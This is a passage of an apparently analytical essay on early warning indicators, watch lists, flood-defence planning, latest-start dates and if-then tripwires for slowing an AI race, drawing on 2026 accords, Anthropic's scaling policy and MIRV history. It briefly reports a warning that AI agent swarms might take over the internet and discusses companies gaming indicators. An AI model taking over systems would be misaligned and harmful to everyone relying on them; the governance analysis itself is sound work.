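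Kaminsky later combined the indicators into a single probability of crisis, giving more weight to the less noisy ones. Berg and Pattillo asked how useful this would have been to someone before the Asian crisis of 1997. They counted an alarm whenever the estimated probability was above 25%. From May 1995 to the end of 1997, counting each country once a month, the results were:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
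|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 |

The alarm sounded in 25% of the months before a crisis. A crisis followed 37% of alarms and 24% of the months without an alarm, so the model was only slightly better than guessing. Thailand, where the Asian crisis began, had an estimated crisis probability below 17% throughout 1996, while Brazil, which had no crisis in 1997, was consistently above 30%. Two other models that Berg and Pattillo tested gave no useful forecasts.

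The table also shows a problem with choosing a cut-off by its noise-to-signal ratio alone. Raising the combined alarm's cut-off from 25% to 50% leaves only six alarms, one of them false, and improves the ratio from 0.61 to 0.07. But the alarm then misses 117 of the 122 months before a crisis. Kaminsky and colleagues wanted cut-offs that balance false signals against missed crises, which also requires judging how much worse it is to miss a crisis than to raise a false alarm.

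Other tests have had mixed results. The economist Hali Edison extended the signals approach and found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well, but had several weaknesses. IMF staff have tracked several models since 1999. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports that one long-horizon model did better than guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' scores, while two short-horizon models from the private sector generally did poorly.

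The 2008 crisis was even harder to predict. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, examined more than sixty possible causes and couldn't link most of the commonly suspected ones to the countries where it struck. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Predicting Crises, Part II*, the only reliable predictor of how badly a country suffered was how much its share prices had risen beforehand. Economists have since built models that would have predicted the crisis in many countries from credit growth, asset prices and external imbalances, but they had the advantage of hindsight. Berg and Pattillo show that a model of the 1994–95 crises failed to predict the Asian crisis, and that a version revised afterward succeeded because of a few apparently small changes.

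### What an alarm means and when to act on it

The chance that an alarm will be followed by a crossing depends on the base rate, which is how likely a crossing was before the alarm. Suppose an AI race has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold in a given year, and an indicator gives an alarm before 80% of crossings and in 10% of years without a crossing. In a thousand such years, there would be 50 crossings, 40 of them with an alarm, and 950 years without a crossing, 95 of them with an alarm. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be real, so an alarm would mean about a 30% chance of a crossing. With a base rate of 1%, there would be 8 real alarms and 99 false ones, so an alarm would mean only about a 7% chance.

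The noise-to-signal ratio gives the same answer more quickly. Here it is 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 0.125. An alarm multiplies the odds against a crossing by this ratio, so odds of 19 to 1 against become about 2.4 to 1, and odds of 99 to 1 become about 12 to 1.

Whether a 7% chance of a crossing justifies a precaution depends on how much harm each would do. Suppose a crossing would do twenty times as much harm as the precaution, and the precaution would certainly prevent it. Acting is then worthwhile if the chance of a crossing is above 5%, the point at which the expected harm from doing nothing equals the harm from the precaution. If the precaution works only half the time, the threshold rises to 10%. Any danger the precaution creates, such as handing the lead to a less careful rival, adds to its harm and raises the threshold further.

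An indicator is useful only if it can change the decision. In the example, an alarm justifies acting at either base rate. Without an alarm, the chance falls to 1.2% or 0.2%, so it is better to wait. The indicator changes the decision at any base rate between about 0.7% and 19%. Below that range, the chance is under 5% even with an alarm, and above it, the chance is over 5% even without one, so people should already be acting. This wide range helps a lot with an AI race, because nobody knows the base rate. A pessimist who puts it at 15% a year and an optimist who puts it at 1% could agree to follow the same alarm.

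The currency alarm would have been much less useful to a government. The chance of a crisis was 37% after an alarm and 24% without one, so the alarm could change the decision only if precautions became worthwhile at a probability between those two. For that to be true, a missed crisis would have to cost between 2.7 and 4.1 times as much as the precaution. If a missed crisis cost twenty times as much, the government would have done better to ignore the alarm and take precautions every month.

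Adding indicators doesn't necessarily help. If each of the six changes that could lock in a race has one indicator, and each indicator independently gives a false alarm in 10% of quiet years, there will be at least one false alarm in 47% of quiet years. Waiting for two alarms lowers that to 11%, but misses some crossings that only one indicator would have detected.

### Watch lists from intelligence work

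American intelligence analysts in the Cold War could not estimate the likelihood of a Soviet nuclear attack from past cases, because there were none. Cynthia Grabo, who specialised in warning of surprise attacks for about three decades, wrote a classified textbook on their methods in the early 1970s. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), the version later released to the public, explains that the agencies began around 1948 to list the things the Soviet Union might do before starting a war.

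Analysts build such a list from three kinds of knowledge. The first is logic and long precedent, since any attacker has to supply its forces, move or alert them, and give the order. The second is the adversary's military doctrine. The third, often the most valuable, is how the adversary behaved in a recent crisis. For an AI race, analysts can use logic, and companies' published safety policies are a rough substitute for doctrine, but there is very little evidence of how the participants behave in a crisis.

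*Indicators or Signposts of Change* describes the current practice, in which analysts write several competing scenarios and then make a separate list of observable events for each. Some events will be common to all the scenarios, and others will help to tell them apart. Analysts review the lists regularly to see which scenario fits best. The lists also help people who disagree, because they can argue about a shared list instead of each other's judgement.

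Ramsey and Boerner, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, tried to measure which steps do this. They worked with the 123 indicators listed by the National Indications Center, the office responsible for warning of an attack by the Soviet bloc. Five experienced judges rated 28 of them against seven scenarios, which ranged from a premeditated surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. A rating of +2 meant that the indicator strongly supported the scenario, and −2 that it strongly counted against it.

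The judges agreed closely on many indicators, and some of their disagreements disappeared once they settled what the scenarios meant. Ramsey and Boerner then analysed the ratings of eight indicators. Expanded submarine operations pointed towards general war, and consultation among Communist leaders towards a more limited conflict. But the ratings for limited war and guerrilla war were so similar that the indicators could hardly have distinguished the two.

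The same scale works for an AI race. Loss of verification can serve as the scenario to watch for. In this scenario, by 2029, say, a few hundred chips are enough to train a dangerous model, neither the American nor the Chinese government can tell what the other is training, and talks on a joint slowdown have collapsed. It can be compared with two alternatives. In one, automated research takes off inside a few large, visible data centres. In the other, an ordinary investment boom takes place and the restoring forces hold. The ratings below are guesses, and a real list would need several judges and many more rows.

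| Observable step | Verification lost | Automated research takes off | Ordinary boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on data centres rises by half in a year | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Leading companies shorten their safety testing | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| A tenth of the chips is enough to match last year's best model | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| AI leads most of the research at a leading company | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Outside evaluators lose access they used to have | +2 | +1 | 0 |
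| Developers move training to small, undeclared sites | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| The two governments let each other's inspectors count chips | −2 | 0 | +1 |

Rising spending and shorter testing fit all three scenarios equally well, so their noise-to-signal ratio is in effect one, though they would probably get the most attention. A move to small, undeclared sites separates the scenarios best but is the hardest step to see. Grabo would keep it on the list anyway, since analysts sometimes learn of such things by luck. Telling the scenarios apart matters because they require different measures, namely new ways to inspect if verification is lost and a limit on what AI systems may do without people if research is automated.

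Adding up the ratings would count some evidence twice. Ramsey and Boerner admit that their judges considered each indicator by itself, although in practice several often appear together. For example, a single espionage scare could lead a company both to shut out evaluators and to hide its training sites.

Grabo didn't think that ticking off indicators on a list could produce a warning. Even a great mobilisation involves only a small fraction of the actions on a full list, and analysts see only some of those, so having few ticks is not very reassuring. The agencies also stopped sorting indicators into early and late, because the order was unreliable. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been at the border since early May, while the preparations to suppress the Hungarian revolt of 1956 took only a few days.

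She preferred a chronology that lists every odd event by the date it happened instead of the date somebody reported it. This may show that seemingly unrelated actions started at about the same time. In an AI race, a cancelled safety test, a secret government contract and a sudden purchase of chips might become public months apart but all date from the same fortnight.

### Estimating without any past crossings

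Nobody has yet seen an AI race cross such a threshold, so nobody knows how often an indicator would give warning of one. The 80% in the example above is an assumption. The evidence barely constrains even the base rate. If the race began in late 2022 and has gone four years without crossing its threshold, we can rule out only base rates above 53% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even if there had been five crossings and an indicator had given warning of four, its true hit rate could still be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

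False alarms are hard to measure, even though quiet years are plentiful, because a race can cross its threshold without anything visible happening for years. An alarm that seems false may therefore be correct. A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. The United States did not attack the Soviet missile bases in Cuba in October 1962, because the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. Grabo argues that someone who had concluded that the Americans meant to attack would still have been right. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) also challenges the practice of scoring every warning as either a success or a failure.

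Asking experts is the easiest substitute for a track record. The five judges in Ramsey and Boerner's study gave fairly consistent ratings, but no war tested whether those ratings were correct. Experts can also be slow to accept something new in their own field. According to Grabo, specialists on China most resisted the idea that China would enter the Korean War, and specialists on the Soviet Union were the least willing to believe that it would put missiles in Cuba. Military analysts took ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments had arrived in South Vietnam, but rarely took more than two months to accept later ones. An AI race has no such precedent, so a panel should include people from outside the AI industry, and each member should state beforehand what evidence would change their mind.

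Forecasting tournaments have the advantage of scoring forecasts for accuracy. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. This works well for questions that have an answer within months, such as whether a named company will halve its testing time by June.

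Forecasting tournaments are bad at telling forecasters apart on rare events. Suppose such events have a 5% chance, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 1%. The first forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, will be lower by only 0.0016 on average. That difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 475 separate questions. Tournaments could help to fill in the rows of a watch list, but they are unlikely to settle whether the base rate is 1% or 5%. A good enough indicator, however, would justify the same decision at either rate.

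Related cases, such as financial crises or earlier arms races, are the remaining substitute. Currency models did poorly on the next set of crises even though economists had data on about 70 earlier ones of the same kind, so a hit rate borrowed from a different kind of event deserves even less trust. Related cases are more useful for suggesting steps to include on the list.

### When people know what is being watched

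Companies and governments can also change what an indicator measures once they know somebody is watching it. A company that has to report how long it tests each model could still take the 90 days but do less testing in that time. Berg and Pattillo warn that a successful early warning system might stop working after publication, because governments and lenders would react to it. Sometimes the reaction is good, as when a government fixes the problem and avoids the crisis. But if investors all focus on one number, a bad reading could set off a crisis that might not otherwise have happened. In an AI race, an official alarm that a rival was close to automating its research could likewise make everyone else hurry.

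States that plan an attack work hard to mislead anyone watching. In 1962, the Soviet Union moved thousands of troops, with tanks and missiles, towards Cuba, and Grabo says that not even a rumour reached the West until the ships were at sea. Ramsey and Boerner's judges allowed for deception by treating a sudden softening of Soviet propaganda in a crisis as a sign of general war, because the Soviets might be trying to make the Americans relax.

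Gaming does the most harm when there is no alarm. Suppose rivals learn to suppress half of the alarms that would have come before a crossing, so the indicator catches 40% instead of 80%. With a base rate of 5%, an alarm still means a 17% chance of a crossing, which is well worth acting on. But the chance without an alarm rises from 1.2% to 3.4%. The indicator can also change the decision over a narrower range of base rates, about 1.3% to 7% instead of 0.7% to 19%. The pessimist and the optimist from the earlier example could no longer follow the same alarm, because the pessimist would want to act whether or not it sounded.

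Ramsey and Boerner suggest grouping indicators by how easily the adversary can manipulate them. For AI, public statements and self-reported testing times would be among the easiest. Electricity use, chip deliveries and new buildings would be among the hardest because they are expensive to fake, but they become less informative as software gets more efficient. Random inspections would make reported figures harder to fake.

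An agency could also keep some indicators secret to prevent gaming, since nobody would know what to hide. But secret indicators can't serve as public *tripwires*, which are observable conditions that commit someone beforehand to a stated action. Rivals can't rely on a promise to act if they don't know what would trigger it. An agency would therefore probably need some public indicators that are hard to fake and some secret ones to check them against.

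## Working backwards from the measures that could slow a race

Alarm levels and watch lists help a government judge how likely a race is to become irreversible, but nobody can estimate that well for an AI race. Engineers who protect low-lying cities have a similar problem, because nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. Many of them now ask how far the sea would have to rise before each existing or possible defence stopped working, instead of trying to predict when the water will be too high.

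### Flood defence without a forecast

In 2010 the Dutch hydrologist Jaap Kwadijk and colleagues introduced the term *adaptation tipping point* for the amount of change at which the current way of managing a problem can no longer meet its goals. Even a steady rise in sea level can reach such a point. For example, the designers of the Maeslant barrier, a pair of huge gates that close the waterway to Rotterdam during a storm, allowed for a sea level rise of about half a metre. The sea would take a hundred years to rise that far at 5 mm a year, and fifty years at 10 mm a year. Engineers can therefore agree on how much rise the barrier can handle even if they disagree about how fast it will happen.

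In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues turned this idea into a planning method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners draw a diagram like an underground map, in which each measure is a line that ends at its adaptation tipping point. Each line needs a station before its end where planners can change to another. The map also shows which decisions rule out later ones. A town that builds houses on the only land where it could store floodwater can no longer use that land for storage, even if it later needs to.

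The best-known plan of this kind is Thames Estuary 2100, which the Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London. The agency tracks ten indicators, including the average sea level, the condition of the river walls, public attitudes to flooding and how often the Thames Barrier closes. The barrier can close about 50 times a year before its staff run short of time to maintain it, and it closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14.

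Large defences take decades to plan and build. After the North Sea flood of 1953, London waited almost thirty years for a working barrier. The plan therefore sets trigger levels well below the levels at which the defences would fail. Suppose a defence fails at a rise of 50 cm and a replacement takes thirty years. Work has to start when the sea has risen 35 cm if it is rising at 5 mm a year, or 20 cm if it is rising at 10 mm a year. Because the trigger depends on how fast the sea is rising, the agency has to keep revising the plan. In 2023 it brought forward the raising of some river walls by fifteen years, to 2050, and the choice of London's main defence for after 2070 by ten years, to 2040.

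The measures people have proposed for an AI race have limits too, and most of these can be stated without predicting anything:

| Measure | It stops working when | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company waits by itself | The wait is longer than its lead | Time between rivals' models |
| One country limits its companies' pace by law | Another country catches up | Gap between the countries |
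| Export controls on chips | The other country makes enough good chips, or training needs only a few | Its chip production, and the chips needed to match last year's best model |
| Outside evaluators work inside companies | Companies withhold the evidence, or research moves too fast for people to follow | How much of each report companies redact, and how late it appears |
| Rival governments count each other's chips | Dangerous training fits into sites too small to find | The chips needed to match last year's best model |

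The same quantity appears in two rows, which is another reason to measure it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) provides some evidence about the other limit on export controls. It reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw few Chinese orders for the best Nvidia chip that China may still buy, because Chinese companies were trying to build their own, and that he thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right, China's own production will not make the controls useless soon, although more efficient software still might.

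One weakness of the comparison with flood defence is that rivals may change their pace when they learn of a plan, whereas London's plans do not affect how fast the sea rises.

### The latest date to start

The reasoning behind the trigger levels also works with dates:

latest start = expected date of the threshold − lead time

The result is the point of no return for one measure. Suppose forecasters expect an AI race to cross its threshold in 24 months, with a range of 9 to 48, and a verified treaty takes 30 months. SALT I, the first agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit long-range nuclear weapons, took about that long, from the opening session in November 1969 to the signing in May 1972. On the central estimate, the negotiators should have started six months ago.

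The central estimate could easily be wrong, so it helps to work out the chance that each measure would be ready in time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the threshold comes between 9 and 24 months from now and a 50% chance that it comes between 24 and 48, with every month within each period equally likely. The lead times for the company and the law are also invented:

| Measure | Lead time | Latest start if the threshold is 24 months away | Latest start if it is 9 months away | Chance of being ready if work starts today |
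|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's waiting period | 3 months | in 21 months | in 6 months | 100% |
| A national law | 15 months | in 9 months | 6 months ago | 80% |
| A verified treaty | 30 months | 6 months ago | 21 months ago | 38% |

The latest start date for the treaty has passed, but it still has a 38% chance of being ready in time. That chance is easily high enough to justify trying if crossing the threshold would do twenty times as much harm as the treaty, as in the earlier example about alarms. Waiting another year would cut that chance to about 13%. Anyone who wants to be 90% sure of acting in time needs a measure in place within 12 months, and only the company's waiting period could be ready by then.

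A measure that would be too late can be ready in time if some of the work is done in advance. Suppose twelve of the treaty's 30 months would go into working out how to inspect data centres. If scientists had already done that work, the treaty would take 18 months. Its latest start would be six months from now, and its chance of being ready would rise to 70%. This is the best argument for the tools that *Pacing the Frontier* calls for.

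A measure that takes effect quickly can also allow time to put a slower one in place. If developers worked at three quarters of their present pace, the threshold would be 32 months away instead of 24, and a treaty begun today would be ready two months before it.

### How long things took in 2026

Until 2026 there was almost no evidence about lead times in an AI race. That year brought five attempts at restraint by companies or governments in under four months:

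| Date | What people agreed | Is it binding? | Can outsiders check it? | Did development slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees of rival companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI | No | There is nothing to check | No, and they did not ask for that yet |
| 12 September | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said development should slow, and promised access to outside evaluators | No | Partly, through the evaluators | Not at first |
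| 25 September | The US and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | It sets no limits | Each side can see whether the other uses it | No |
| 29 September | Six companies accepted four layers of safety controls | Only "morally" | Partly, through outside auditors | No, because the controls don't concern speed |
| 19 November | Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI | Apparently not | Hardly | No |

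The July statement was a request for preparation. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party's support, rather than pause now.

By September, Amodei wanted to slow down immediately. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. By the latest-start rule, any measure that needed more than a year was already too late for that danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, but the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei was really arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic. The pace did not fall straight away. In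 its assessment for October, METR still found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before.

The agreement with China was even more modest. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel, or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The agreement doesn't slow AI development, but the channel could matter if an accident looked like sabotage, because a government could use it to explain honestly what had happened.

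Four days later, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Each company that trains frontier models should monitor them, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The accord creates no new legal requirements. It mentions possible future laws only vaguely, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), and OpenAI announced a large set of more autonomous products on the same day. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as if it finished the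 job.

Trump and Xi agreed at the Shenzhen meeting in November that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to a television interview with Bessent reported by AsiaOne. A satellite can't show whether an officer considered a decision or merely approved what a machine proposed, so neither side could easily catch the other cheating.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the restrictions could test the fragile détente. Unlike the five agreements, the restrictions are legally binding, but one rival imposed them on the other. They may slow China without slowing the race, and Bessent defended them as part of keeping an American lead.

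The first clear slowdown by a leading company after September came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. Six weeks is about 45% of a 93-day lead, so the delay is a real sacrifice. No rival clearly joined in, and the day before the announcement Google DeepMind had credited AI self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models.

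Eleven weeks passed between Amodei's call for an immediate slowdown and his company's announcement, even though that step needed nobody else's consent. Governments moved faster when they already had the legal power. In the summer, according to Nolan, the Trump administration used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own. These measures restricted who could use the models but did not stop the companies from developing new ones. Still, they suggest that much of a law's lead time is spent creating the legal power, and a legislature could create that power before anyone needs to use it.

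No group of rivals agreed on a binding limit in the four months after the July statement. That is weak evidence about whether they could do so in thirty months, so there is no good reason yet to assume a treaty would take much less time to negotiate than SALT I.

### Tripwires and if-then commitments

Arguing about whether to begin a measure also takes time. With a tripwire, people are meant to have that argument beforehand. The best-known tripwires in AI are *if-then commitments*, which Karnofsky (2024) describes in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and will delay using or developing the model until they are. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped devise such policies in 2023, one of their original aims was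 to make companies work urgently on protections.

Karnofsky suggests several criteria for a good tripwire. There should be a plausible account of how the capability could cause harm, and the possible damage should be very large, roughly tens of billions of dollars or more. The capability should be one that might appear fairly soon. Protection should be difficult, because if it were cheap and quick, companies could introduce it now. The capability should also be described precisely enough to guide what he calls a *limit eval*, the hardest test that people could realistically run. For a biological weapon, that might mean having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task of equal difficulty. A model that fails easier tests probably hasn't reached the tripwire, but if a model passes the hardest test, there is no practical way to show that it is safe.

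One of his six proposed tripwires is the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, defines this threshold in two ways. The first is that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further. The baseline is the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. Doubling that pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold instead.

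OpenAI uses a different threshold. The highest level for AI self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its framework requires either a superhuman research agent or several months of producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Two companies could therefore each apply their own rules correctly and still disagree about whether automated research had taken off, so a tripwire for the whole race would need one shared definition.

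When a model crosses Anthropic's threshold, the company promises ambitious security projects, thorough logging of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and reports that outsiders review. It commits to delay in only two situations. In the first, it has a model past the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor close to this level can make a strong argument that its own models are safe. The commitment to delay therefore doesn't cover a close race between companies that doubt one another's precautions.

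### How tripwires fail

A tripwire can come too late to leave time for a response. Suppose that inspections stop working once 1,000 chips are enough for dangerous training, and that agreeing on a new kind of inspection takes 30 months. On the estimate mentioned earlier, the number of chips needed for a given ability halves about every eight months. It would fall by a factor of 13 in 30 months, so the tripwire should be at about 13,000 chips. The estimate's range runs from five months, which would put the tripwire at 64,000 chips, to fourteen months, which would put it at 4,400. If automated research cut the halving time to one month, the tripwire would have to be at about a trillion chips, far more than exist, so no tripwire based on the number of chips needed could give 30 months' warning.

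A lead time also has to include the time people need to notice that somebody has crossed the tripwire. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date.

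A company can also interpret its tripwire generously. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the best estimate just below twofold and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, but METR's range of about 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether the speed-up is above or below twofold.

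By November, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The company wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, concluded from METR's report that it already had (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). At the end of the month, Constantin wrote that Anthropic had said it met the threshold. A similar dispute has arisen over OpenAI. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the July break-in at Hugging Face might have reached the level that OpenAI's policies call "critical", at which the company had pledged to pause development. OpenAI did not confirm this.

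Some reinterpretation is reasonable. In July, Anthropic revised its threshold to clarify that it would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other obstacles offset the gain, leaving the overall pace steady. The company's reason was that the threshold is supposed to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits has been hard to define. Karnofsky expected companies to begin with educated guesses and refine them, and a badly chosen tripwire that nobody could move would be worse than one that could be revised. But a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own revisions, especially when it is close to the threshold. An outside body could be required to approve any change, or changes could apply only to models that the company has not yet begun to train.

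The most serious failure is a company abandoning the tripwire because its rivals are racing. Anthropic once promised to stop training if its models became too capable for its protections. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because an executive saw no sense in making such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". In its policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

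The argument may well be correct for a company pausing alone. But every company in a race can use it, so the tripwires may all fail at once. Anthropic did say it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and in November it delayed its next model despite having dropped the promise. But rivals could not have counted on that delay beforehand, and a tripwire can restrain a race only if each company believes the others will keep to it.

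### Speed limits on AI research

Amodei's November proposal would make such commitments legally binding. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five rules, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and accept outside evaluators similar to bank supervisors. Government testers or licensed third parties could block a model's release and even its training. Capability thresholds would serve as legal tripwires, holding back models whose safety had not kept up.

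The remaining rule is a speed limit, which would require a company that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve the next one. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) that Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. He says Anthropic may lengthen its wait, and that even a short one stops a company from immediately using a new model to develop its successor.

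A waiting period requires less judgement than a tripwire because nobody has to decide whether a model is dangerous. It also acts directly on the feedback loop in automated research. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes 0.89 times as long as the last. If the first takes a month, the doublings would in theory become infinitely fast after about nine months. A fixed wait after each one makes that impossible. If every new model doubled efficiency and all progress stopped during the wait, these would be the limits:

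| Wait | Share of a 93-day lead | Most new models in a year | Largest gain in efficiency in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 26 | 67 million times |
| 60 days | 65% | 6 | 64 times |
| 90 days | 97% | 4 | 16 times |

A 14-day wait would barely restrain a real runaway, whereas a wait of 60 or 90 days would restrain it a great deal. But a company that adopted the longer waits alone would lose most of its lead, which probably explains much of the difference between what Amodei recommends and what Anthropic does. The table exaggerates both the lost lead and the restraint, because a company can continue its research with the older model while it waits.

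A company could also respond by training fewer models with bigger jumps between them, which would mean fewer waits but might be more dangerous than many small steps. Anthropic's rule still allows a new model to do safety and security work during the wait, so somebody would have to decide which research counts as safety. Evaluators with access to a company's logs could probably check most of this, but outsiders could not.

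Suppose a new frontier model takes four months to develop and a 60-day wait extends that to six months. Progress then slows to two thirds of its former pace, and a threshold that was 24 months away is now 36 months away. That would leave enough time for the 30-month treaty. But if only American companies wait, a Chinese company that is six months behind and keeps its pace reaches the same threshold in 30 months. A limit in one country, however strict, can't postpone the threshold by more than that country's lead, unless its rivals depend on copying it.

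According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A six-month lead would give the treaty just enough time, and a longer one would give it more than enough. With the 93-day lead that Raschka measured, the threshold would move only to about 27 months away, and the treaty would be three months late.

An international speed limit on self-improvement would avoid this, but Amodei thought it would be harder to agree on than two other measures. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible, followed by joint testing of models before release. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other, and argued that going only "somewhat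 fast" gives up little strategic advantage. That seems right if both sides slow down and can check each other. But each government would have to verify what a model is doing inside the other's data centres, which is much harder than counting missiles.

A law in the United States would be easier to verify, but it needs support in Congress. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Investors seemed less worried, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day he announced the delay and the 14-day wait. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that slowing down a little would lower a company's share price.

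## How past arms races test the method

Nobody can yet check a latest start date or a tripwire for an AI race against the outcome, because the race isn't over. The outcomes of older arms races are known, so we can ask whether each had a point of no return, whether anyone predicted it, and whether the prediction was right.

### Missiles with several warheads

In the 1960s the United States developed MIRVs, missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets. Strategists worried about them because they increased the advantage of striking first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys only 500 silos. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles.

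Satellites could count silos but not warheads, whereas radar and ships could observe test flights. Critics therefore argued that a ban on multiple-warhead missiles had to come before either side finished testing. In *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, Potter (1977) quotes Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, who told the Senate that several small warheads could replace a large one without changing the outside of the missile. Inspectors would have to open the nose cone at short notice or X-ray it from close by, and Scoville doubted that either country would allow this. Muskie, a senator from Maine, warned in October 1969 that once the missiles were in place, arms control would be virtually impossible without detailed on-site inspections (*Importance of Arms Limitation Negotiations*, 1969). He wanted the United States to stop testing for six months and to resume only if the Soviet Union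 tested.

The first American test flights had taken place more than a year earlier, on 16 August 1968, a few days before the two governments were due to announce arms talks. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969. On 9 April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging the president to propose that both sides suspend deployment of new strategic weapons. The resolution wasn't binding, and the first MIRVed Minuteman III missiles went into their silos that June.

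SALT I took 30 months to negotiate. Under the latest-start rule, talks on a treaty of that kind would have had to begin by December 1967, eight months before the first test flight, for it to be ready by June 1970. A simple halt to testing could have been much quicker. According to Arms Control Wonk (2016), such a halt was feasible to monitor without inspections, President Nixon's own advisory committee told him so, and worries about verification did not decide the matter. At the 1970 talks, the United States offered a ban with inspections that the Soviet Union was sure to refuse, while the Soviet Union offered a ban that left it free to test and so to catch up.

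SALT I froze the number of missiles but left out MIRVs, as Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* explains. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973, sooner than the White House had expected, and was deploying them by 1975.

The original reason for MIRVs had weakened. They were meant to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, but the Soviet Union had stopped extending its only such system in 1968, according to a 1971 statement in the Congressional Record. The United States went ahead with MIRVs anyway. This looks like hysteresis, since the build-up continued after the pressure that started it had eased.

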